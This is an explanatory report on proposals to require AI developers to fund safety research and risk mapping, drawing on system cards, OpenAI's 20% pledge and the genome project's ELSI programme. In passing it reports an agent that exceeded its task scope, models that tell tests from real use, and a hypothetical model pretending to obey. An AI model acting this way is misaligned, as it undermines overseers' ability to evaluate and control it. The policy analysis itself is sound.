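# Requiring AI developers to fund risk mapping alongside research: proposals, precedents and the case for slowing development

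## What it means to tie AI research to the study of its risks

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. They largely decide for themselves how much to spend on making a model more capable and how much on finding out what harm it could do. Various proposals would limit that choice by requiring whoever pays for AI research to also pay for a study of its dangers. One would reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety. Others would charge the whole industry to pay outside researchers, or hold a model back until somebody has assessed it.

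Supporters of such a rule hope it will improve knowledge of AI's harms and slow development. A rule can do one without the other, depending on how it works.

### From money to release

Developers fund frontier models with money from investors, large technology companies and customers who pay to use earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers had also announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions. Much of this spending is a bet on future earnings. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

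Bengio and colleagues divide the work that this money buys into six stages, which overlap in practice:

1. **Data collection.** Staff gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it. They can remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge.
2. **Pre-training.** The model processes this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips, and the running time on them, go by the name of compute.
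3. **Post-training.** Developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they do not. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.
4. **System integration.** Engineers join the model to a chat window, web access and other software, including filters that block harmful requests and answers.
5. **Release.** The company's own staff may use the system first. Paying customers or the general public follow.
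6. **Monitoring and updates.** The developer watches how people use the system and corrects faults.

The search for harm usually begins with threat modelling, which means working out step by step how somebody could do damage with the model, or how the model could do damage unaided. Testers then measure whether the model has the skills this would require, such as breaking into a computer network. In red-teaming, people or automated programs play the attacker and look for weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Audits and written impact assessments are also common. Developers often publish the main results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

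Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests for skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons, hacking ability, the ability to do AI research, and misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the model's makers intended. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had capabilities relevant to making known biological and chemical weapons, but not new ones. It released the model with extra biological safeguards, despite some unfavourable test results. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), without the protections it adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers many of the same areas, with separate assessments of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

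A developer's response to a bad test result depends mostly on rules it has written for itself. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document built around "if-then commitments" under which the company takes a stated step if tests show that a model has crossed a stated danger threshold. OpenAI and Meta wrote that they would halt development at their highest tier, while Amazon committed only to withholding such a model from the public until suitable mitigations were in place.

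The company usually decides whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A developer can also change its commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this practice into law, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the European Union's AI Act.

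AI developers used to do most of their risk work around public release, but they have been moving it earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process for models before the company's own staff use them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different precautions for each phase: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release.

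None of this work can reliably show that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that a red team which finds nothing may only have lacked access or resources. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in operation. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to check a developer's decision before release that a risk is acceptable. An obligation to do more risk work would have the same weaknesses and would lead to more testing with methods that miss things.

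### Four kinds of work on one model

Debates about funding safety tend to treat several activities as one, although they cost different amounts and produce different things. An imaginary model called Heron, whose developer wants it to find and fix bugs in large programs, helps to distinguish them.

**Capability research** makes AI models able to do more. For example, Heron's engineers train it on longer and longer repair jobs until it can work through an entire hospital records system without help.

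**Safety research** makes AI models less likely to cause harm, and includes testing them and studying how they work. A team trains Heron to refuse when a user wants to exploit a fault rather than repair it, and builds a monitor that raises an alarm when Heron tries to reach a network it shouldn't access.

**Risk mapping** is systematic work to find out what harms a technology could cause, to whom, and how likely and severe they would be. Here the investigators look beyond the model itself and ask how many hospitals run software with the kinds of faults Heron can find, how many would-be attackers lack only the skill to find them, and what happens to patients when the records go down for a week.

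An **impact assessment** is a documented study of likely consequences, made before a decision to fund, build or release something. Heron's investigators write up their findings, compare releasing to everyone with releasing only to hospitals, and give the document to the decision-makers before they decide.

Risk mapping, safety research and product development can overlap, especially in a developer's accounts. Suppose Heron attacks a mock hospital network in a laboratory. The exercise is risk mapping if the investigators use the result to estimate harm, and safety research if they use it to check a safeguard. It may also have commercial value, since a model that finds more faults is a better product. A developer that has to show a certain level of safety spending will be tempted to count the whole exercise. It could also spend a large safety budget entirely on refusals and monitors without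 studying which hospitals are exposed.

### Three forms of obligation

The usual argument for requiring developers to fund risk mapping is that other people may bear the harm their systems cause. If Heron helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the patients suffer and the developer may never pay for the damage, particularly when nobody can trace the attack to a design choice. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure that leaves companies with too little reason to invest in reducing harm. Competition weakens that incentive further, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

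Lawmakers or funders could respond with a minimum safety share, a levy or an approval condition.

| Obligation | What the rule demands | Who pays | Who does the study | What happens if the findings are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | At least a stated fraction of a developer's budget or compute goes to safety research | The developer, from its own budget | Normally its own staff, or contractors it picks | Nothing automatic; its managers decide |
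| Levy | Firms in the industry make compulsory payments into a fund that others control | All the firms that the levy covers | Researchers whom the fund's managers choose | The fund can publish; stopping the work takes a separate power |
| Approval condition | Work may not proceed, or a product may not go on sale, until an assessment is complete or a reviewer has accepted it | Usually the developer | The developer, an independent evaluator (a person or body outside the company) or a public agency | If the rule requires acceptance, the work waits, changes or ends |

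A minimum safety share is the easiest of these to write down and perhaps the easiest to satisfy on paper. Its effect depends on what counts as safety research and what counts as the total. A developer that already devotes a tenth of its compute to safety would not have to change anything under a rule requiring a tenth.

A levy lets people who do not profit from the answers choose the research questions. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers hold internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can examine, and that independent researchers often lack the computing resources to study training methods as well as company staff can. A fund could rent the computing resources, but researchers would still need access to the models.

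An approval condition can require either that the developer complete an assessment or that a reviewer accept it. If the law requires only a completed assessment, Heron's developer can file a report that predicts serious harm to hospitals and release the model the same day. If a reviewer must accept the assessment, the reviewer can block the release by rejecting it. The timing of the check also matters. A check before sale comes after the developer has paid for training and possibly used the model internally for months, but before training there is no finished model to test.

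In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and offered early guidelines. Unlike a legal condition for approval, a requirement that a company sets for itself is one it can also waive.

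A government could combine the forms, for example by using a levy to pay the reviewers who decide on approval.

### How risk work lengthens a development cycle

A development cycle is the time from starting work on one model to releasing it and starting on the next. Risk work can lengthen it by taking money or compute from capability research, by taking calendar time, or by producing findings that lead the developer to stop or change the project. All three happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework.

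OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models while they use tools and pages staff when something looks wrong. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored models. The estimate applies only to monitored activity, not to OpenAI's total compute.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while staff strengthened and attacked their own research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, with no restart date, because restarting depended on smaller runs providing more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier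 research" but did not estimate how much later its models would ship.

Findings can also affect a model close to release. In late September, OpenAI postponed a launch after its own researchers raised security concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026). In another case, a finding changed the product with little effect on the schedule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity on the one for general use.

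OpenAI faced costs and delays together because it was dealing with an emergency. A legal obligation need not combine them, and a minimum safety share can easily take compute and do nothing else. Suppose training Heron needs 900 units of compute and the developer's chips supply 100 units a month, so training takes nine months. If a rule reserves 10% of compute for safety research, and the developer previously did none, Heron gets 90 units a month and training takes ten months. In general, a share *s* multiplies the training time by 1/(1 − *s*), so a share of one third would stretch nine months to thirteen and a half. But the rule doesn't require a waiting period. The safety team works alongside the engineers, and managers may release Heron on the planned day even if the team reports that Heron endangers hospitals.

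The developer could avoid even the extra month by raising its supply to about 111 units a month, which would give Heron 100 units again and return training to nine months. The rule would then raise the model's cost without delaying it, a likely outcome for a company with easy access to capital and chips.

An approval condition can delay a release while using few resources. A six-week outside review between training and release might need only a handful of specialists and hardly any compute, but it adds six weeks unless the reviewers can do most of their work during training. If they find a serious problem and have the power to refuse approval, the delay lasts until the developer solves the problem or gives up.

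Some supporters also expect that investors would press developers less hard for speed, making development cycles even longer. They argue that investors could not count on a quick return if developers had to pay for risk work on every model and might wait months for the results.

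## The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

The best-known proposal for minimum safety spending sets it at one third of AI research budgets. Two groups of scientists called for that figure a week apart in October 2023, as governments prepared for the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain.

The first call came on 24 October in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The paper asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use", an amount it called "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it with colleagues including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

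The second came out of the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The 19 signatories of the meeting's statement included researchers from China, the United States, Britain and Canada. In the statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D". They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

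Neither group proposed making the share compulsory, although both wanted governments to compel other things. The Ditchley signatories asked for mandatory registration of powerful models and for independent audits. They also wanted developers to convince regulators before releasing a system that it would not cross agreed red lines, and to do the same during training for the most advanced models. Developers and funders were supposed to commit voluntarily to spending a third of their AI research budgets on safety, so a law requiring this would go further than either text.

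The two calls were not independent, since six people signed both, including Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Nobody signed the Ditchley statement on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would have had to provide much of the funding.

That October, Insurance Journal reported that some companies were already objecting that regulation would bring high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies did. He may be right about regulation in general, but that doesn't show what spending a third of a developer's research budget on safety would achieve.

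### What would count as safety, and why a third

The October paper listed five research problems. Developers needed better ways to oversee models that can produce false but convincing answers, to make models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and to understand how models work internally. They also needed to detect dangerous capabilities earlier and to prepare for failures that were still only theoretical, such as a model that pretends to obey.

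In May 2024, *Science* published a revised version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which expanded the list to nine entries. It added methods to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations AI affects, tests of whether a model is inclined to use its dangerous capabilities, assessment of risk in society, and tools to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

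Of the nine entries, only the one on risk in society comes close to risk mapping. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that researchers must learn to assess risk "in a societal context, with complex interactions and vulnerabilities". They did not say how to divide the money among the nine, so a developer could spend its whole third on the other eight. Neither version defines "ethical use", which gives developers still more freedom to spend the money on other work.

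The *Science* paper gives several reasons for spending heavily on safety but no calculation that arrives at a third. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety. More computing power and bigger models would not solve the problems the paper listed, so dedicated work on them had to be funded. Until that work succeeded, a careful developer would have to choose between building unsafe systems and falling behind less careful rivals. The paper also argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Jan Brauner, a co-author, complained in a University of Oxford announcement that the field was pursuing capabilities with safety and ethics "as an afterthought".

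These arguments support spending far more than 1–3% on safety, but they would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The comparison with capability funding comes closest to explaining the choice of a third, but only loosely, because if everything outside safety is capability research, capabilities would still get twice as much as safety. The figure looks more like a statement of priority than an estimate of what the work would cost.

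### What a third does to a research budget

The pace of development depends more on where the safety money comes from than on the share itself. A hypothetical lab that spends $10 billion a year on research, with 5% going to safety and 95% to capabilities, could raise the safety share to one third in two ways.

| Invented lab | Safety research | Capability research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |
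| One third by moving money | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion | $10 billion |
| One third by adding money | $4.75 billion | $9.5 billion | $14.25 billion |

If the lab moves money within its existing budget, capability spending falls by about 30%. If it raises new money instead, it keeps spending $9.5 billion on capabilities and increases its total budget to $14.25 billion, so that capabilities make up two thirds. Investors put in the extra $4.25 billion, all of it for safety. Both approaches satisfy the rule, so, as with Heron's extra chips, the rule need not slow anything unless the lab cannot or will not raise the extra money.

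Rapid budget growth reduces the effect of even the 30% cut. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is a doubling every six months. If the invented lab's research budget grew as fast, its capability spending would return to $9.5 billion about three months after the cut, with safety still at a third. The lab would then stay about three months behind the spending path it would otherwise have followed. At a lab with a flat budget, capability spending would stay 30% lower for as long as the rule lasted.

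The *Science* paper proposes separate measures for stopping dangerous work. It argues that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and that developers should have to prove that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Anyone who wants a third of the budget to go to safety in order to slow AI down would also need one of these approval conditions, or a rule that stops labs from increasing their total budgets.

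### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The closest thing to a trial of such a share was a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, three months before the October calls. Gan recounts that the company committed 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team that was to do the work.

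The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023 and none that it secured later. If the company's compute then doubled every year, the promised amount would equal 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four, without OpenAI breaking its promise. OpenAI also didn't specify how much of the 20% the team should receive in any given year.

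Even so, OpenAI reportedly fell short of its 20% pledge. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. The same month, Fortune cited unnamed people familiar with the team who said OpenAI had never supplied the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

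Outsiders had no accounts to check any of this against, so they depended on departing staff and anonymous sources. OpenAI had also chosen the number itself, announced it publicly and put one of its founders in charge, which are better conditions than a reluctant company would offer. A reserved share evidently needs somebody outside the research organisation who can see the allocation and insist on it when a product team wants the same chips.

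### What developers spend now

The most direct recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic released the estimate in September with other indicators of the pace of AI development. It explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing that development.

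The estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan points out, and a week in which a large training run started or finished could look quite different. The 6% is also a share of research compute, so it excludes salaries and the compute that serves customers. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, includes the company's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic's safety work may therefore take up a larger share of its research budget than of its research compute, though the published figures are not enough to calculate how much larger.

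Gan collects estimates that put research at between half and three quarters of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending in 2024 and 2025. If Anthropic's $5.56 billion in compute spending for the second quarter of 2026 was divided in the same way, 6% of the research part would be about $170 million to $250 million a quarter, and a third would be about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because the calculation combines data from a week in July with spending from the previous quarter and assumes that every unit of compute costs the same.

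There seems to be no comparable figure for OpenAI or Google, so outsiders have to count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)*, an analysis on a personal website, used an AI model to judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers concerned safety. By that measure, the safety share had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The analysis acknowledges that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and publications are a poor guide to how much a developer spends on safety staff.

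Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimated the cost of testing models for dangerous capabilities. It guessed that two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same work. That is about a thousandth of the cost of training a future model, which the essay put at $25 billion at least. This is a commentator's estimate for one kind of testing, so it does not show how much developers spend on safety. It does suggest that the tests legislators most often discuss would use very little of a safety budget set at a third of AI research spending.

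No frontier developer or government appears to have adopted the one-third share. Measured in research compute, Anthropic's share would have to rise more than fivefold from 6% to reach it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee, but, as Gan notes, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A minimum share still appears in proposals such as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that the government require some percentage of compute to go to safety research.

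### Defining and auditing the share

A developer required to spend a third of its research budget on safety would first look at how it labels its existing work. The hypothetical lab needs another $2.83 billion of safety research. Suppose its $9.5 billion for capabilities already includes $3 billion for reliability testing, protection against hackers, and filters that keep a chatbot from embarrassing its customers. All of this work has some connection with safety, so the lab could pass the threshold by reclassifying it, without hiring any researchers or changing any projects.

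A narrow definition would prevent this, but regulators would have trouble writing one. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) studied how specific the law should be about various safety practices. They generally favour precise rules or close oversight where a company's interests diverge from the public's, because the company may otherwise exploit loopholes. For research on AI's risks, however, they recommend keeping the requirement fairly abstract for now. Experts agree on some promising directions but largely disagree about which matter most and how best to pursue them, so a detailed list could commit developers to the wrong work.

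They suggest that government AI safety institutes might outline the main research areas, and perhaps what share developers should spend on each, while companies, universities and civil society choose the methods. They think the law could already be more specific about access for outside researchers. This division of labour seems sensible, although it moves the hard decision to the institutes. An official would still have to rule on whether a given project counts as safety research, and would face opposition from the company's lawyers.

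Verifying how much a company spends on safety is a separate problem. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both may consist of training runs on the same chips. In the registration document for its share sale, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans and assesses as a whole rather than by workload. An auditor would need records the company does not routinely keep: a label for each computing job, a rule for classifying jobs with two purposes, and some account of how staff spend their time.

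Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor figures such as the compute split. The evaluators could check whether a sample of computing jobs had been labelled honestly, but they could not settle what should count as safety research. The arrangement is also voluntary and does not bind competitors that refuse such access. The AI Futures Project prefers transparent safety research, which would help because other scientists could judge whether published work was really about safety. Some work has to stay secret, though, including detailed studies of how a model could help somebody make a weapon.

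Even if developers labeled their spending honestly, some of the work counted as safety would also make models more capable. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Schuett and colleagues list it among the ways to make a model safer, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, so a developer would have paid for it without a rule.

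The overlap matters little to someone who wants safer models, since a safety improvement that also sells still makes models safer. It matters more to those who hope the rule will slow development, because some of the money they meant to divert from capability research would still fund it. A regulator could exclude work with commercial value, but that would penalise developers for making safety useful. It seems better to count such work and expect the rule to slow development less.

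The field may also not be able to use so much money. The hypothetical lab would raise its safety spending almost sevenfold, from $0.5 billion to $3.33 billion, and if every large developer did the same at once, they would compete for the same few experienced researchers. Salaries might rise faster than output, and developers would fund weak projects to reach the one-third target.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial reply. Researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the problems, so more effort may bring progress, although Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. They also propose prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a solution if somebody produces one. These would attract people from outside the companies and pay mainly for results. Even if researchers are scarce, safety work may still have plenty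 of uses for chips. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a great deal of compute, either for experiments in advance or for monitoring models while they run. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, added roughly 20% to the compute of the models it covered.

These replies are more convincing for safety research in general than for risk mapping. Finding out which hospitals run vulnerable software takes investigators, time and the hospitals' cooperation, and chips are a poor substitute for any of these. If developers spend most of the third on compute, the study of consequences could advance very little. Phasing in the share over several years would give universities time to train people, but it would also slow the response to a danger that supporters regard as urgent.

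A spending requirement measures only effort, even when the money reaches the right people. One developer could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model, while another could spend a twentieth and find the flaw that mattered. Supporters of a spending rule can reply that the alternatives are weak too, because safety tests are too unreliable for a regulator to simply demand a safe result and measure whether it has one. A budget is at least set before the model exists, and it can keep a safety team in place through a year when sales are poor or a rival is ahead. Both of the October 2023 texts paired the share with outside evaluation of the models, and the *Science* version added safety cases that regulators would assess, so neither relied on the spending figure alone.

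## Research grants that required a study of consequences: the Human Genome Project and Stanford

No government appears to have made a frontier AI developer spend a fixed share of its budget on safety, but since 1990 the United States has reserved part of its genetics budget for studying the consequences of genetics. Stanford University has tried withholding AI grants until applicants explain how their work could harm society and how they would reduce that harm.

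### A reserved share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to map and read the complete sequence of human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy led the American part. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was the project's first director at the NIH. He told a press conference in October 1988 that some of the project's money would go to studying its effects on society, as Dolan, Lee and Cho recount in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022).

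The history of genetics was one reason to worry about the project. American states had used eugenics to justify mass sterilisation, and it had inspired the perpetrators of the Holocaust. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH that ran the project, later described a more practical worry in its *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. Doctors would be able to detect many genetic disorders years before they could treat them. In the meantime, people might learn that they were likely to develop an incurable disease, and their insurers and employers might learn it too.

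The new programme was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Watson started it without a clear idea of what it should study, according to *From reading to writing genomes*. The 1990 call for proposals listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, the ownership of genetic discoveries, and philosophical questions about what counts as health. The programme covered more than risk mapping, and some of its money went to educating doctors and the public.

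The NIH gave ELSI 3% of its genome budget in 1990, 4.7% in 1991 and an average of 5.1% from 1992 to 1995. The Department of Energy had reserved nothing until a Senate hearing in 1989, when Al Gore, then a senator, told one of its officials that setting money aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. The department then gave ELSI a steady 3%.

Congress turned the NIH's practice into law in 1993. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the genome institute to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its genome research money on ethical and legal issues. The director can waive the minimum for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals met the required standard. A minimum safety share for AI could include a similar exception, since one objection to a large share is that it would force developers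 to fund weak projects. The genome institute seems to have had little need for the exception. Applications rose from just over 20 in the first year to about 75 a year, of which it could fund between a fifth and a quarter. Dolan and colleagues show that ELSI still received slightly more than 5% of the institute's grant budget every year from 2018 to 2021.

The ELSI rule sets aside a minimum share of the budget, but it resembles a levy in one way. Most of the money goes to outside academics who compete for grants, so the laboratories that sequence DNA don't study the consequences of their own work. But the institute that pays those laboratories also chooses which ELSI proposals to fund.

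### What the money bought

The NIH's spending on ELSI started small, at about $1.5 million in 1990, and rose to $6.3 million in 1995. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the institute had spent more than $58 million in total and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The rule stayed in force after the project ended, so the reserve has kept growing with the institute's budget. It reached $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

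In its first six years the NIH programme funded 126 projects and related activities, which produced more than 150 articles and books. A University of Florida team examined which genetic tests were coming and how insurers might use them. A Johns Hopkins team set out to collect the experiences of people with genetic conditions in dealing with health insurers. The National Research Council studied whether DNA evidence was reliable enough for the police and the courts. These projects were fairly close to risk mapping, because the researchers studied who could be harmed and how.

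Some of this work reached lawmakers, though slowly. In 1991 a working group of outside experts advising the programme set up a task force on genetic information and health insurance. Two years later the task force recommended that insurers should not be able to use genetic information to deny or limit cover. In July 1995 the working group held a workshop with a breast cancer partnership, and it published further recommendations against genetic discrimination. NHGRI reports that the drafters of several bills in Congress and the states considered these recommendations. Representative Louise Slaughter sponsored a bill on genetic discrimination in health insurance during that period.

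By 2003, more than 40 states had passed laws against genetic discrimination, many of them based on model language that came out of ELSI research, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). In 2008, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurance and employment. Dolan and colleagues count the act among the results of ELSI research. They also say ELSI findings informed a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, in which the court limited patents on DNA.

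The programme deserves some credit for the 2008 act, but it is hard to tell how much. Thirteen years passed between Slaughter's early bill and the final law, and many other people campaigned for it in that time. The favourable accounts also come from interested parties, since NHGRI was reviewing its own programme and Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI funds. Still, there is good documentary evidence that the programme funded a study of a possible harm, which led to written recommendations that were available to the people who drafted the bills. One could not hope for much more from risk mapping that has no power of its own.

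### Money without power over the science

Critics of ELSI have complained from the start that the programme produced scholarship but did not influence the science. Some suspected that Watson had wanted this. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group from 1995, reported hearing Watson say at a policy meeting that the aim had been a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes Watson as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked."

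The working group got some things done, but in 1996 it came into conflict with the institute. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as director, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Andrews resigned, citing interference in the group's budget and in the positions it took. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, wanted the group to be independent of the institute. He also called a split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for social consequences absurd, and suggested an even split instead.

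Collins and a colleague at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. In December 1996 the committee concluded that the working group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and proposed moving the broader policy questions to a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The remaining members of the working group resigned. Its successors at the institute had a narrower job, mostly analysing past grants and suggesting priorities for new ones.

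Dolan and colleagues offer two readings. Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda, or the policy work may simply have moved to other federal committees as a result of the evaluation, although few of those were truly independent of the NIH either. On both readings, the group that had tried to turn research into policy ended even though the 5% remained. Reserving money by law therefore does not protect the independence of the people who advise on how to use it.

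The 5% rule also gave ELSI researchers no say over whether a sequencing grant went ahead. By 2005 the institute's own advisers had concluded that the programme was legally unable to make effective policy recommendations to Congress or the president. Bioethicists worried that scholars who depended on the project for money would criticise it less, or would study only its applications and never ask whether the project itself was wise.

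One reasonable defence of the programme is that before it existed, hardly anybody had published on the social effects of a new technology in a form that policymakers could use, so a commission appointed in 1990 would have had little to read. Dolan and colleagues think the public is best served when agencies outside the NIH make national science policy, but that it would be a mistake to demand that every ELSI programme show a direct effect on policy. The second view seems right to me only if somebody else has the job of acting on the research, and for much of ELSI's history it was unclear who did.

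Even a statutory minimum has not made ELSI researchers feel secure. NHGRI's *GSWG Council Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory group thought it imperative that the institute tell researchers it valued ELSI work and still had money for it. That same month, the institute was preparing to renew its main ELSI grants (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026).

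### Whether ELSI slowed the genome project

The project finished early and under budget. Its leaders had told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end in 2005. They completed a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. They announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two and a half years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion.

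The project finished early, but it might have finished sooner still without ELSI. Any delay was small, though. If money alone had limited the pace of sequencing, and ELSI had taken 5% of the budget throughout, the thirteen years of work would have taken about twelve years and four months with full funding, so the delay would have been roughly eight months. The true figure was probably much lower, because sequencing depended heavily on better machines and methods, which more money in 1992 could not simply have bought, and from 1998 the public project was also racing a private company, Celera.

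ELSI may have helped the project go faster. Some participants and observers saw the reserve as a political concession that Watson was willing to make for the sake of the science, and his remark about avoiding attacks fits that view. If the programme reassured a few sceptical members of Congress, it may have protected a budget many times its own size. Nobody can measure that effect, but supporters of slower AI development should take it seriously, because spending a modest share of a budget on the study of consequences can make a technology more acceptable and so easier to fund.

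Other governments copied the idea and also set aside small shares of funding. The Netherlands earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have allocated between 2% and 5%. Shares of this size can build up a field of study, but they could hardly slow the research whose budget they come from. ELSI received $23 million in 2021, whereas a third of NHGRI's grant budget would have been about $146 million.

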